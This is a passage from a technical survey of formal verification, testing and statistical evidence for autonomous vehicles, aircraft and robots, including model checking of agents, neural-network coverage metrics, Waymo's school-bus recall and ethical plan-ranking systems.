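Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the work. They used AJPF to check the actual code of a single agent, without assuming how long messages and responses would take to arrive. They then modeled a leader and three followers as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached, and checked these with another model checker, Uppaal. This model leaves out the agents' beliefs and reasoning and keeps only their inputs and outputs. Uppaal verified the properties in less than three seconds. One property is that a vehicle receives the leader's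 agreement only after the vehicle behind the gap has made room. Another is that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, a range that depends on engineers' estimates, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change.

The paper proves that the two sets of results can be combined as long as no requirement mixes belief with time. An example of a mixed requirement is "the agent must believe within five seconds that it has permission". The argument also depends on the timed model matching the code. Kamali and colleagues built that model by hand, then derived formulas from it and used AJPF to verify that the code satisfies them. This is reasonable evidence of a match, but they considered automatic translation a stronger solution and left it for later.

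*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, by Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), added a check on space. A vehicle first claims room in the next lane and turns the claim into a reservation only if it decides that moving there is safe.

The most worrying result in the 2016 paper is that the verified code had no procedure for keeping the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay, or for breaking up the platoon when the delay could not be fixed. Adding these two procedures increased the number of states so much that AJPF could not verify any property. Each new yes-or-no perception can double the number of combinations at every step, so two perceptions give four combinations and twenty give over a million. Kamali and colleagues therefore had to leave out both procedures, even though they were stored plans that people could write in advance.

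### Road junctions

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, formalized three of the fourteen rules on road junctions in the UK's Highway Code. Drivers must watch for other road users and wait for a safe gap, stop at a stop sign, and give way to traffic on the main road where the signs or markings require it. Alves, Dennis and Fisher verified 18 properties of a timed design with Uppaal and 12 properties of the agent's code with AJPF. One of the latter is that the car never enters the junction while it believes that a road user is there:

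□(A enter → ¬B road_user)

AJPF explored 703 states for each property and took between 6 and 10 seconds. It was this fast partly because the example has only one agent on a grid of nine positions, and the check does not cover the agent's speed, trajectory or ability to avoid collisions. The results also come from a single arrangement of three road users, only one of whom is somewhere the car could go.

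The perception abstraction can leave out difficult judgements, such as whether a gap in traffic is safe. The Highway Code tells drivers to wait for a large enough gap, and judging this is the hardest part of pulling out of a junction. In the simulation, the environment picks "safe gap" or "no safe gap" at random and passes the result to the agent. The proof shows that the agent follows this input, but a real car would need other software to judge whether the gap is safe.

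The number of states is a poor measure of how demanding a check was. Checking the Executive's 365 states took almost two hours and about 1.7 billion Java instructions, while checking the 703 states at the junction took only 30 to 45 million instructions. Fernandes and colleagues report 25,465 states for a simulated taxi making one trip among three fixed obstacles. It is more useful to know which inputs the model checker could vary and which the engineers had fixed.

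### Formulas and rules that are wrong as written

A model checker can give the correct result for a formula that doesn't express what its author wanted. Kamali and colleagues wrote their lane-changing rule in two ways. The stronger version forbids a lane change unless the vehicle believes the leader has agreed. The weaker one, which they present as a special case, covers only runs in which the agreement never arrives. A vehicle that changed lanes one second before receiving the agreement would violate the stronger formula but satisfy the weaker one.

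A more serious problem is that the first AJPF property in the road-junction paper is printed without an "always" in front. The paper describes the property as requiring an agent that has stopped at a sign to take up the goal of entering the junction under the right rules. Without the "always", in standard temporal logic, the condition applies only to the first moment of the run, before the agent has stopped, so the formula is true whatever the agent does afterwards. Engineers call this a vacuous pass, and they can guard against it by checking that the condition becomes true at some point, or by breaking the program on purpose to see whether the check fails.

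Sometimes a formula expresses a rule correctly, but the rule itself is bad. When the taxi in Fernandes and colleagues' simulation cannot avoid a crash, it must choose the obstacle that will do the least damage to the vehicle, and AJPF verified that it follows this rule. The rule is harmless in a simulation with three labelled obstacles, but on a street it would lead the taxi to hit a pedestrian rather than a wall.

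A rule can also lose a condition when engineers simplify it. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher describe a car that has a green light while a pedestrian hurries across the junction. Their proposed system, which they had not yet implemented, gives the safety of road users a value of 10 and obedience to traffic rules a value of 9, so it recommends braking. They count this as breaking a rule. But the Highway Code lets drivers go on green only if the way is clear, and a rule that included this condition would not have conflicted with safety. Where rules do conflict, the agent needs a way to choose which one to break, and engineers can verify that choice too.

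### Combining proof with simulation and physical tests

*Verifying autonomous systems* recommends a different method for each layer: tests in real environments for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for the control layer, and formal verification for the agent. The model of the world used in formal verification can still be wrong, but a simulator can help to correct it, as the Executive's 500-foot rule shows.

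With a few exceptions, the Rules of the Air forbid flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. Webster and colleagues could not express distance with simple alerts, so they gave AJPF a small physical model with positions, headings and speeds. In this model, an intruder flies straight at the aircraft without changing course. AJPF varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet from the intruder.

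They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the sensor at full range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. A likely reason was that the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, whereas the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees per second. When they added this turn rate to the model, the distance fell to 929 feet, and AJPF again found no violation. The model still overestimated the distance by 109 feet, but the simulator's distance was also above the limit, by 320 feet.

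However, more realistic models may test less of the agent's program. In the simple version, the model checker could switch the intruder alert on or off at any moment, so it tested the agent in every situation that involved an alert. In the physical model, an alert occurs only if an aircraft comes within range, so some parts of the program may never run. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

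Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between design-time models and the real world the "reality gap". Physical tests can expose it, but they are often slow to set up, and early in development they can endanger the testers. He cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This is encouraging, but those engineers already knew what they were looking for. The Executive's fuel bug was also present in every simulated flight, but nobody saw it because no flight was short of fuel.

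Kamali and colleagues ran their platooning software in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and on outdoor rovers. Such trials can test the assumptions behind a proof. For example, their timed model assumes that a vehicle always finishes adjusting its spacing within 5 to 15 seconds. If a rover took 20 seconds, the engineers would know that the proof did not apply to it. They could then change the number in the model and rerun Uppaal, which takes a few seconds.

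## Why the same evidence is hard to get for planning and learning

Engineers can correct a wrong number in the platoon model and have a new proof within seconds, but they can't do this for a planner that has just devised a route nobody has seen or a neural network that has learned to recognise pedestrians. Four features of planning and learning hinder proof and systematic testing, so engineers have to rely on counting failures, which works well for everyday situations but badly for rare ones.

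### Too many outputs to list

An engineer can read a BDI agent's stored plans, but a planner assembles its plans from single actions. Suppose an aircraft's brakes fail on landing and the aircraft takes ten seconds to stop. If the planner can choose among five steering angles every half second, there are 5^20 possible plans, or about 95 trillion. The planner would never produce most of them, but engineers have to analyse the planner itself to find out which ones it would.

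A planner can't discard detail the way a model of a BDI agent does, because a few degrees of steering may be the only difference between a route that misses someone by two metres and one that hits them.

A neural network that detects pedestrians might answer only yes or no, but nobody can list which inputs lead to which answer. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so checking the images one by one is infeasible. Proofs about whole regions of inputs do exist for some networks.

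### A network has no branches to cover

Coverage measures such as MC/DC are of little use for the code that runs a neural network, which mostly multiplies and adds. The same lines run for nearly every image, so a single test can produce full statement coverage.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed neuron coverage as an alternative. A network consists of neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into one number. A neuron is activated if that number exceeds a threshold chosen by the tester, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Testers can therefore use neuron coverage to distinguish a less thorough set of tests from a more thorough one, which they cannot do with code coverage.

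Other experiments were less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites a result in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% neuron coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour still appeared beyond that point. Both results can be right, because coverage depends on the network and the threshold. But a tester can raise the score just by lowering the threshold, so coverage is a poor basis for a safety standard.

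Later coverage measures are finer. One divides the range of values each neuron took during training into sections and requires tests to reach every section. Another adapts MC/DC, using pairs of tests in which a change of sign in one neuron, by itself, changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that computes several of these measures and reports results on networks including TaxiNet, which helps keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line.

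The adapted version keeps the form of MC/DC, but its results are much less meaningful. If a pair of tests shows that being on the runway affects whether the aircraft brakes, an engineer can say whether that is correct. Engineers can't make the same judgment about a neural network because nobody knows whether, for example, neuron 212 should affect neuron 87.

Several studies have examined whether higher coverage goes along with better testing. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) took a standard method for generating images that fool a network and altered it to raise neuron coverage as well. The new tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and were skewed towards some of the network's possible answers.

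Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated tests with a tool that seeks high coverage, then retrained networks on them. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and the tool was less effective than a standard attack that ignores coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported a similar finding.

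*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a plausible explanation for why coverage had looked so promising. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, occur throughout the finely divided space that these measures define, whereas natural images are sparse in it. Tools that raised coverage were also searching for adversarial examples, and they probably found faults because of that search rather than the higher coverage.

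Researchers still disagree about newer coverage criteria. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that works layer by layer. Even a measure that tracked a network's quality would not by itself show that the whole machine is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) considers neural coverage only limited evidence of the whole machine's safety.

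### Words without a formal definition

A model checker can verify that a car always issues a command to stop when its neural network reports a pedestrian ahead. This check doesn't require a definition of "pedestrian". Verifying the network itself would require a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, which is largely why engineers use a network.

Instead, developers use photographs that people have labelled. The labels specify what the network should answer for those photographs, but not for others that might show a child in a dinosaur costume or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van.

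Zheng and colleagues suggest that a perception component should output its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which its answers are reliable along with the label, and that it should report "unknown" when those conditions fail. Engineers could check much of this, and the car could respond cautiously to an "unknown", but the component could still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

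Words like "polite" pose a similar problem for planners. Charisi and colleagues point out that designers can implement such terms only in a reduced form, by fixing one clear interpretation. A designer might decide that merging politely means never making the car behind brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can check whether a plan stays within that limit. In dense traffic, however, a car that stays within it may wait at the end of a slip road for minutes, and the drivers stuck behind it won't consider that polite.

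Official standards don't fill this gap. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) write that nobody can yet turn written standards into formal specifications for verification tools, and that most standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty. They call a system reliable if it makes good decisions in all situations, including rare ones where it must override a rule, such as by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash, but they leave open what counts as a good decision. That is reasonable in a paper about certification, but it means that the specification is least detailed where the planner takes over. For example, pilots have a head-on rule that specifies which way to turn, but no such rule covers what to hit when the brakes fail.

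### Evidence that expires

Suppose developers retrain a pedestrian detector because it performs badly in snow. Retraining adjusts weights throughout the network, many of which also affect how it detects pedestrians in sunshine. The earlier tests were run on the old network, so strictly speaking they don't apply to the new one. If a system keeps learning in use, the version engineers tested may be replaced within a day.

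A change can also invalidate evidence about parts of a system that did not change, as happened at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,067 vehicles. Drivers must remain stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then set off again and passed the bus.

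Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or a school bus. In August 2025, Waymo issued a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October and had updated every affected car by 17 November.

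Waymo did not specify in the recall report whether the new prediction method was learned. Editing a rule can cause the same kind of trouble, but engineers can then rerun the model checker on the whole program, as Webster and colleagues did. For a prediction method with no formal specification, the nearest equivalent is to repeat all the driving.

### How much failure-free driving is enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Engineers who see no failures can be confident at level C that the true probability is below p once that chance has fallen to 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

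n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence and for small p, this is very nearly 3 divided by p.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses this reasoning to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this.

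If one death occurs, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only set an upper limit on it, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. If they were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die over that distance.

Exceptional cases are harder still to test because the cars seldom encounter them. To be 95% confident that the system mishandles a given type of emergency less than 1% of the time, engineers need 299 such emergencies without a failure. If the emergency occurs once in 100,000 trips, that takes about 30 million trips. A company with 1,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day would need about four years to complete them, compared with about 22 minutes for 299 ordinary trips.

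These calculations treat all 299 emergencies as samples of the same kind of event. If brake failures in wet conditions differ from those in dry conditions, and engineers want the same assurance about each, they need 299 of each. Someone must also notice every failure, and the software must stay the same throughout, because each release that could affect the response resets the count to zero.

The same problem applies to software without machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued against relying on testing alone for any life-critical software. In aviation, the usual target for such software is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this, which is around 340,000 years for one copy of the system or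 34 years for ten thousand copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli also considered a popular solution, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and at such low rates this takes as much testing as before.

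Their result applies to an aircraft's stored plans as well as its planner, but engineers have other evidence about the stored plans. A model checker can set the belief that the brakes have failed to true and explore what the agent does next, without a real brake failure.

### Making emergencies happen in a simulator

Engineers can do something similar for planners and networks by deliberately causing the emergency in simulation. If the brakes fail on every simulated trip instead of one in 100,000, 299 trips are enough. Engineers then multiply the result by the real frequency of brake failures to get the risk per trip. This method is called importance sampling, and in this example it makes testing 100,000 times faster.

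The method works only if the simulated emergencies resemble the real ones. An error in how often an emergency happens is easy to correct. If brakes really fail once in 20,000 trips, the risk per trip is five times what the engineers thought, but their 1% ceiling for each emergency still holds. But if the simulator only simulates complete brake failure, and real brakes usually fail on one side and pull the aircraft off course, the 299 successes may be very weak evidence that the system can handle a real failure.

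Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to create emergencies in simulation. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 in a study of a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The program controls disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise and the other pilot's manoeuvres. It earns a reward for causing a near-collision, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. Over many attempts, it learns to produce the most probable near-collisions it can find.

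This search is a good way to find faults before the system carries passengers. It doesn't yield a failure rate, because its cases are not a random sample. If it finds nothing, the system may be safe, the search may have been poor, or the simulator may be unable to produce the accident. The ranking of accidents also relies on the engineers' estimates of how likely each disturbance is.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to test a self-driving car so that they could estimate its crash rate. Most of a normal drive is uneventful and gives such training little to learn from, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. The trained drivers behave normally most of the time but make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, when it is likely to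 reveal a weakness. Feng and colleagues then estimated the ordinary crash rate by weighting each crash by how probable those moves are in real traffic.

They tried the method on a real car on test tracks, with simulated traffic, and reported evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. That speed-up would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

The weights come from a model of how people normally drive, so the estimate is only as accurate as that model is for rare events, which have the fewest recordings. Such a model would include a lane change that is too sharp, but probably not a pedestrian whom another car throws into the lane, as in the Cruise crash. If a move has zero probability in the model, the simulation will never produce it, however long it runs.

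Developers can replay real emergencies instead of inventing them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Using real crashes is an advantage over generating them from a model, but the sample contains only accidents that human drivers have, so it leaves out failures like the Cruise car's pull-over.

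### What a very large fleet can show

The other reply to Kalra and Paddock is to drive the miles. According to its safety page, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
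|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the most serious category, the percentages imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo produced this comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check much of it. The company has to report its crashes to NHTSA, it publishes the data behind its figures, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The human figures come from police records for the same counties. They exclude motorways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, but made no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything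 makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, the cities have no appreciable snow, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars keep to city roads the company has mapped in advance. These limits restrict where the result applies, but their effect would have to be very large to cancel a reduction of 82%. On those mapped roads, the software almost certainly causes fewer injuries than the average driver would.

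Waymo considers its mileage too small to test for a difference in deaths and doesn't report them separately. A rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely be enough to show a difference.

The total also pools every version of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and it evaluates each new release separately before deployment. But a passenger rides with only one release. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. The software with the school-bus fault was on the road from mid-September to mid-November, so it drove roughly 18 million miles at that rate. If nobody had died in that time, the formula would have shown only that the death rate was below about 15 times the human rate.

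The fault didn't show up in the crash figures because none of the cars hit anyone. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, emphasised that there had been no collisions and said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, but 23 passes without a collision show only, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 12% of such passes end in one, and even a tenth of that risk would be unacceptable for children getting off a bus.

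The software update did not end the violations. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings on a 12 January case. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, then sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. To a bystander, this looked like the earlier violations, but it had a different cause. A count that combines violations from both causes can't show whether engineers have fixed either one.

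NHTSA later opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, because Waymo had linked 12 citations to the original fault in about seven weeks of autumn 2025, and at that rate even a month of school without one would be very unlikely. But a citation depends on someone recording the violation, and the formula includes only failures that somebody notices.

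The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 violated a different assumption, that trials are independent. Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, which *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) attributes to the loss of traffic lights. A single dead traffic light is a minor event, and a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet many of them. But a power cut puts out the lights across whole districts, so many cars meet the same problem at the same time, and each stalled car makes the streets harder for the rest. A thousand cars in one power cut are therefore closer to one trial than to a thousand independent ones.

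Waymo's crash figures would include a stalled car only if another vehicle hit it. They would not include a case where the stalled car forced an ambulance to take another route.

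## Verifying the choice between plans when every plan breaks a rule

Engineers can verify the agent that chooses among a planner's plans, even if they cannot verify the planner. The earlier figures give an aircraft with failed brakes about 95 trillion possible routes. The agent receives only a few of these, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate, and does not examine the routes themselves. Four concerns allow 16 possible labels, so three routes can have 4,096 combinations of labels, and a model checker can try them all.

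### Why a veto is not enough

In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher trace explicit ethical reasoning in machines to a governor that Arkin and colleagues built at Georgia Tech for autonomous weapons. Whenever the weapon's software proposed lethal force, the governor gathered evidence about the situation, compared it with a list of prohibitions and obligations, and vetoed any action that broke one. If the action passed, the governor searched for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

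A veto suits a weapon because the weapon can always hold fire, but an aircraft rolling down a runway without brakes has no similarly safe option. A governor that vetoed every route with a risk of collision would veto all three, and the aircraft would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, which is the worst of the three routes. Ethan therefore ranks the plans and lets the agent break a rule when every alternative is at least as bad.

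### How Ethan chooses

When Ethan's agent needs a plan for a goal, it goes through these steps:

1. It collects the plans whose guards hold and removes any that it has already used for this goal.
2. If none are left, it sends the planner the goal and a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the current context.
3. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate.
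4. The agent ranks the plans and begins the most ethical one.
5. It keeps checking its perceptions as it acts. If the plan does not achieve the goal, the agent goes back to the first step.

The first step stops the agent from turning right forever in front of an intruder, but it also rules out a plan that failed once, even if it would work now.

The agent sends the planner a list of the concerns that matter but not their ranking. Dennis and colleagues chose this design in 2013 because an operator might want to keep its ethical policy private. The design also helps with verification, because the agent makes all the ethical comparisons itself, where a model checker can examine them.

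The concerns start as a short general list, ranked from most to least serious: harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Designers then make the list concrete for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. This step can change the ethical ranking. The general list ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the concrete list for brake failure ranks it as less serious than a collision with airport hardware. The 2013 paper does not explain the change, which does not affect the agent's choice of route here but could in another case.

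The ranking works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the first letter decides unless it is the same. Let n_r(p) be the number of concerns of rank r that plan p might violate, with higher ranks for worse violations. To compare plans p and q, the agent finds the highest rank r at which n_r(p) and n_r(q) differ. The plan with the smaller number at that rank is more ethical, whatever happens at lower ranks. If the numbers never differ, the plans are equally ethical. (The printed definition has two clauses, the first of which mistakenly compares a plan with itself, but this is clearly what it means.)

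The ranks for brake failure are 4 for hitting a manned aircraft, 3 for hitting people, 2 for hitting airport hardware and 1 for damaging the agent's own aircraft. In another of the paper's cases, the aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The ranks there are 5 for hitting people, 4 for damaging critical infrastructure, 3 for hitting objects on the ground, 2 for breaking the 500-foot rule and 1 for damaging the aircraft.

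| Case | Plan | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | 2, 1 |
| Brake failure | Turn right | 3, 1 |
| Brake failure | Continue straight on | 4 |
| Low fuel | Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Low fuel | Field with people | 5, 2 |
| Low fuel | Empty public road | 4, 2 |

With failed brakes, the agent turns left because the worst concern this puts at risk has rank 2. Going straight would put only one concern at risk, but it has rank 4. With low fuel, the agent first rules out the field with people. The other two plans each risk one concern of rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3. Landing in the field with power lines risks a concern of that rank and landing on the road does not, so the aircraft lands on the road.

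### What the model checker proved

The proofs in the 2013 paper cover the case where the intruder keeps approaching head-on and the agent has three new plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule, which has rank 2. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, which has rank 4. An emergency landing risks that same collision, a collision with objects on the ground (rank 3), and breaking the 500-foot rule (rank 2). AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail, and checked the agent's behaviour for every resulting order of attempts.

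Dennis and colleagues verified one property for each concern. The property for collisions with objects on the ground is:

□(B concern(objects) → B others_violate([objects, aircraft]))

The property requires that the agent choose a plan that risks hitting objects on the ground only if every untried plan carries either the same risk or the worse risk of hitting an aircraft. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property.

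AJPF had no way to refer to ethics, so the researchers gave the agent extra beliefs about which plans it had tried and which concerns those plans put at risk. They consider this undesirable because beliefs that exist only for verification could affect how the program runs.

These properties are also weaker than the ranking, because together they guarantee only that the worst concern the chosen plan puts at risk is no worse than the worst in any other plan. Suppose a faulty agent that was low on fuel chose the field with power lines instead of the road. Both plans put critical infrastructure at risk, so properties of this form would still hold, and AJPF would not report the mistake. Dennis and colleagues write that further, similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

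The 2016 article by Dennis and colleagues covers more cases. According to Dennis's slides, the researchers varied the aircraft's situation in three ways. One was to let fixed plans succeed or fail, as with the intruder. Another was to use plans with no names or details and assign them every combination of violated concerns. Using AJPF, the researchers confirmed that the agent always selected the least unethical plan. This result is the best evidence for the ranking itself because it does not depend on the choice of scenario.

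The remaining check, which Dennis and Fisher describe in their 2024 paper, fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. An aircraft has to make an emergency landing and has up to four options: an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field with people. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. The researchers checked, among other things, that the aircraft landed on the road only if it had no empty field.

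This check uses simpler labels than the 2013 version. The road and the field with power lines both risk only property damage, so the agent ranks them equally. With the longer labels, the road was clearly better. An agent can therefore follow its ranking perfectly in both versions and still treat the same two landing sites differently, depending on how much detail the planner puts in the labels.

### What the labels leave out

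People wrote the prototype's plans and labels in advance. The proofs take the labels as given, so they do not show that a real planner could predict which concerns a route would violate. They also do not show that the planner has offered the best available route.

A label also doesn't record how likely a harm is. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a right turn will hit the member of staff on the airfield. If it adds "people" to the label, the agent treats the turn as if it were aimed at him. If it leaves "people" out, the right turn risks only damage to the aircraft, and the agent prefers it to the left turn through the runway lights. So the planner needs a cut-off for how likely a collision must be before it goes on the label. The choice of cut-off is an ethical decision, and it is built into the planner, which nobody has verified.

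Dennis and colleagues also state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. A field with one person in it and a field with fifty would get the same label. Because higher ranks always come first, no amount of property damage could outweigh a slight injury to one person. Many people would accept that for an aircraft, but it would be a strange rule for a delivery robot deciding whether to brush past someone's elbow.

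Simon Kolker is first author of two later papers on uncertainty, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which Dennis lists in *Publications*.

Ethan's ranks also apply only within one context. Suppose a car has one list for driving near a school, on which blocking the road has rank 1 and passing close to children has rank 2. It has another for driving near an ambulance, on which blocking the road has rank 1 and delaying the ambulance has rank 2. If the car meets an ambulance outside a school, neither list determines whether it should pass close to the children or delay the ambulance. Dennis and colleagues recognised this problem in 2013. They suggested that, for contexts the designers did not foresee, the place could have its own agent. An aircraft entering an unfamiliar airfield would send its general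 concerns to the airfield's agent and receive a concrete list in return. They left this for future work.

### Predicting consequences with a simulator

A robot can assign the labels itself if it simulates each action before taking it. Winfield, Blum and Liu built such a system, which they call a consequence engine, and tried it on small wheeled robots. One robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others stood in for people and headed towards the hole. The first robot could save a "human" by moving into its path, because the "human" would swerve to avoid a collision.

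The robot scores a predicted outcome 0 if nobody comes to harm, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot carries on towards its target. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, even if this breaks the usual rule against collisions. The robot diverted a lone human every time. When there were two humans, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

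Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in 2015 in a form that AJPF could check. In one check, they verified the engine without a simulated robot or hole. The engine had to choose among four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the human collides with something, the robot falls, or the robot collides with something. This gives 65,536 possible cases. They proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, every other action would do so too.

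Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every other action would either do the same or cause the human to fall or collide. This is what the designers intended, but it means the robot would destroy itself to avoid bumping into someone. They acknowledge that a minor problem for a human may sometimes be acceptable if it saves the robot, and that their language could not express this.

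In another check, the engine ran in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF could not prove that the humans never fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach. According to the slides, it did prove that if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, that human does not fall.

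The researchers exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how often someone would fall. The first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move caused this. Neither human was in danger yet and all the safe actions were equally ethical, so the robot picked the safe square nearest its target in the far corner. By the time the second human was in danger, the robot was on the wrong side of the hole.

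The exact probability applies only to the grid, where the robot always saves at least one human and saves both about 28% of the time. The physical robots saved at least one human 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can reach any square in a single step. The humans also moved differently in the two versions. But the far corner points to a more general weakness. The engine predicts the results of only one action at a time, so it can follow its ethical priorities at every step and still move to where it can no longer help.

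### Asking for more options

A consequence engine compares only the actions it receives. The original robots' controller could offer every square of a grid, but most places allow far too many movements to offer them all. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot with a separate ethical layer that can request more options.

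The layer simulates the tasks the robot's controller proposes. If all of them would leave a human too close to danger, it calls a small planner, which suggests three points on the human's predicted path where the robot could intercept the human. The layer simulates these interceptions too, and a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent picks the best task from the whole set. A log records the agent's beliefs and comparisons so investigators can later reconstruct why it chose a task.

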